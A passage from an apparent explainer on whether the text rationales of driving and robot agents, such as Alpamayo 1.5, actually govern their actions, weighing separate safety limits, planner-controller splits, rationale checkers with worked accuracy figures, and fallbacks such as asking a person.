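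Alpamayo 1.5 seems to have learned a limit for stopped cars that fill its lane, but not for pedestrians. An engineer who builds the limit as a separate component can decide which cases it covers.

A separate component also makes it possible to explain accurately what happened when the limit takes effect. If the detector stops the car while the text reads "road clear, keep going", the system can log that the detector overrode the text, which explains the stop. A single network that computes the path from both the text and the images has no such override to log.

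Agents with a separate planner and controller already have some of this division. If the controller never receives the user's request, the subgoal can actually influence the choice of object without any reward for consistency, and mistakes in the planner's text don't affect the finer movements. But without the request, the controller can't correct a wrong choice of object.

### Checking the rationale before the agent acts

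Another option is to check the text before it can affect the action. Suppose 10 of every 100 rationales misdescribe the scene, and a checker correctly classifies 81% of the accurate ones and 81% of the inaccurate ones. Those rates give the same balanced accuracy as Foutter and colleagues' critic had on scene descriptions, measured against Gemini's labels.

| Rationales | Pass the check | Fail the check |
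|---|---|---|
| 90 accurate | 72.9 | 17.1 |
| 10 inaccurate | 1.9 | 8.1 |

Among rationales that pass the check, 97% are accurate, compared with 90% of all rationales. But a quarter of all rationales fail, and two thirds of those are accurate. The checker may also do worse when it matters most, because it usually relies on the same cameras. If fog hides a pedestrian, the rationale may omit the pedestrian and the checker may find nothing wrong.

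Correcting the text instead of rejecting it avoids some of this waste, but when Karnik and colleagues tried this in Alpamayo 1.5, collisions clearly decreased only in the hard scenes. Wu and colleagues' method checks the movement against the plan, so it would also help a robot carry out a wrong plan. Checking the text for accuracy also doesn't make the agent's actions depend on it. Engineers would still have to build or train in that dependence, and test for it by overwriting the text and seeing whether the actions change.

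A system that rejects a rationale also needs a fallback. It can write a new rationale, which takes time, or act on the images alone, which leaves the action unexplained. It can also stop and ask a person. A kitchen robot could perhaps do that for a quarter of its rationales, but a car on a motorway could not.
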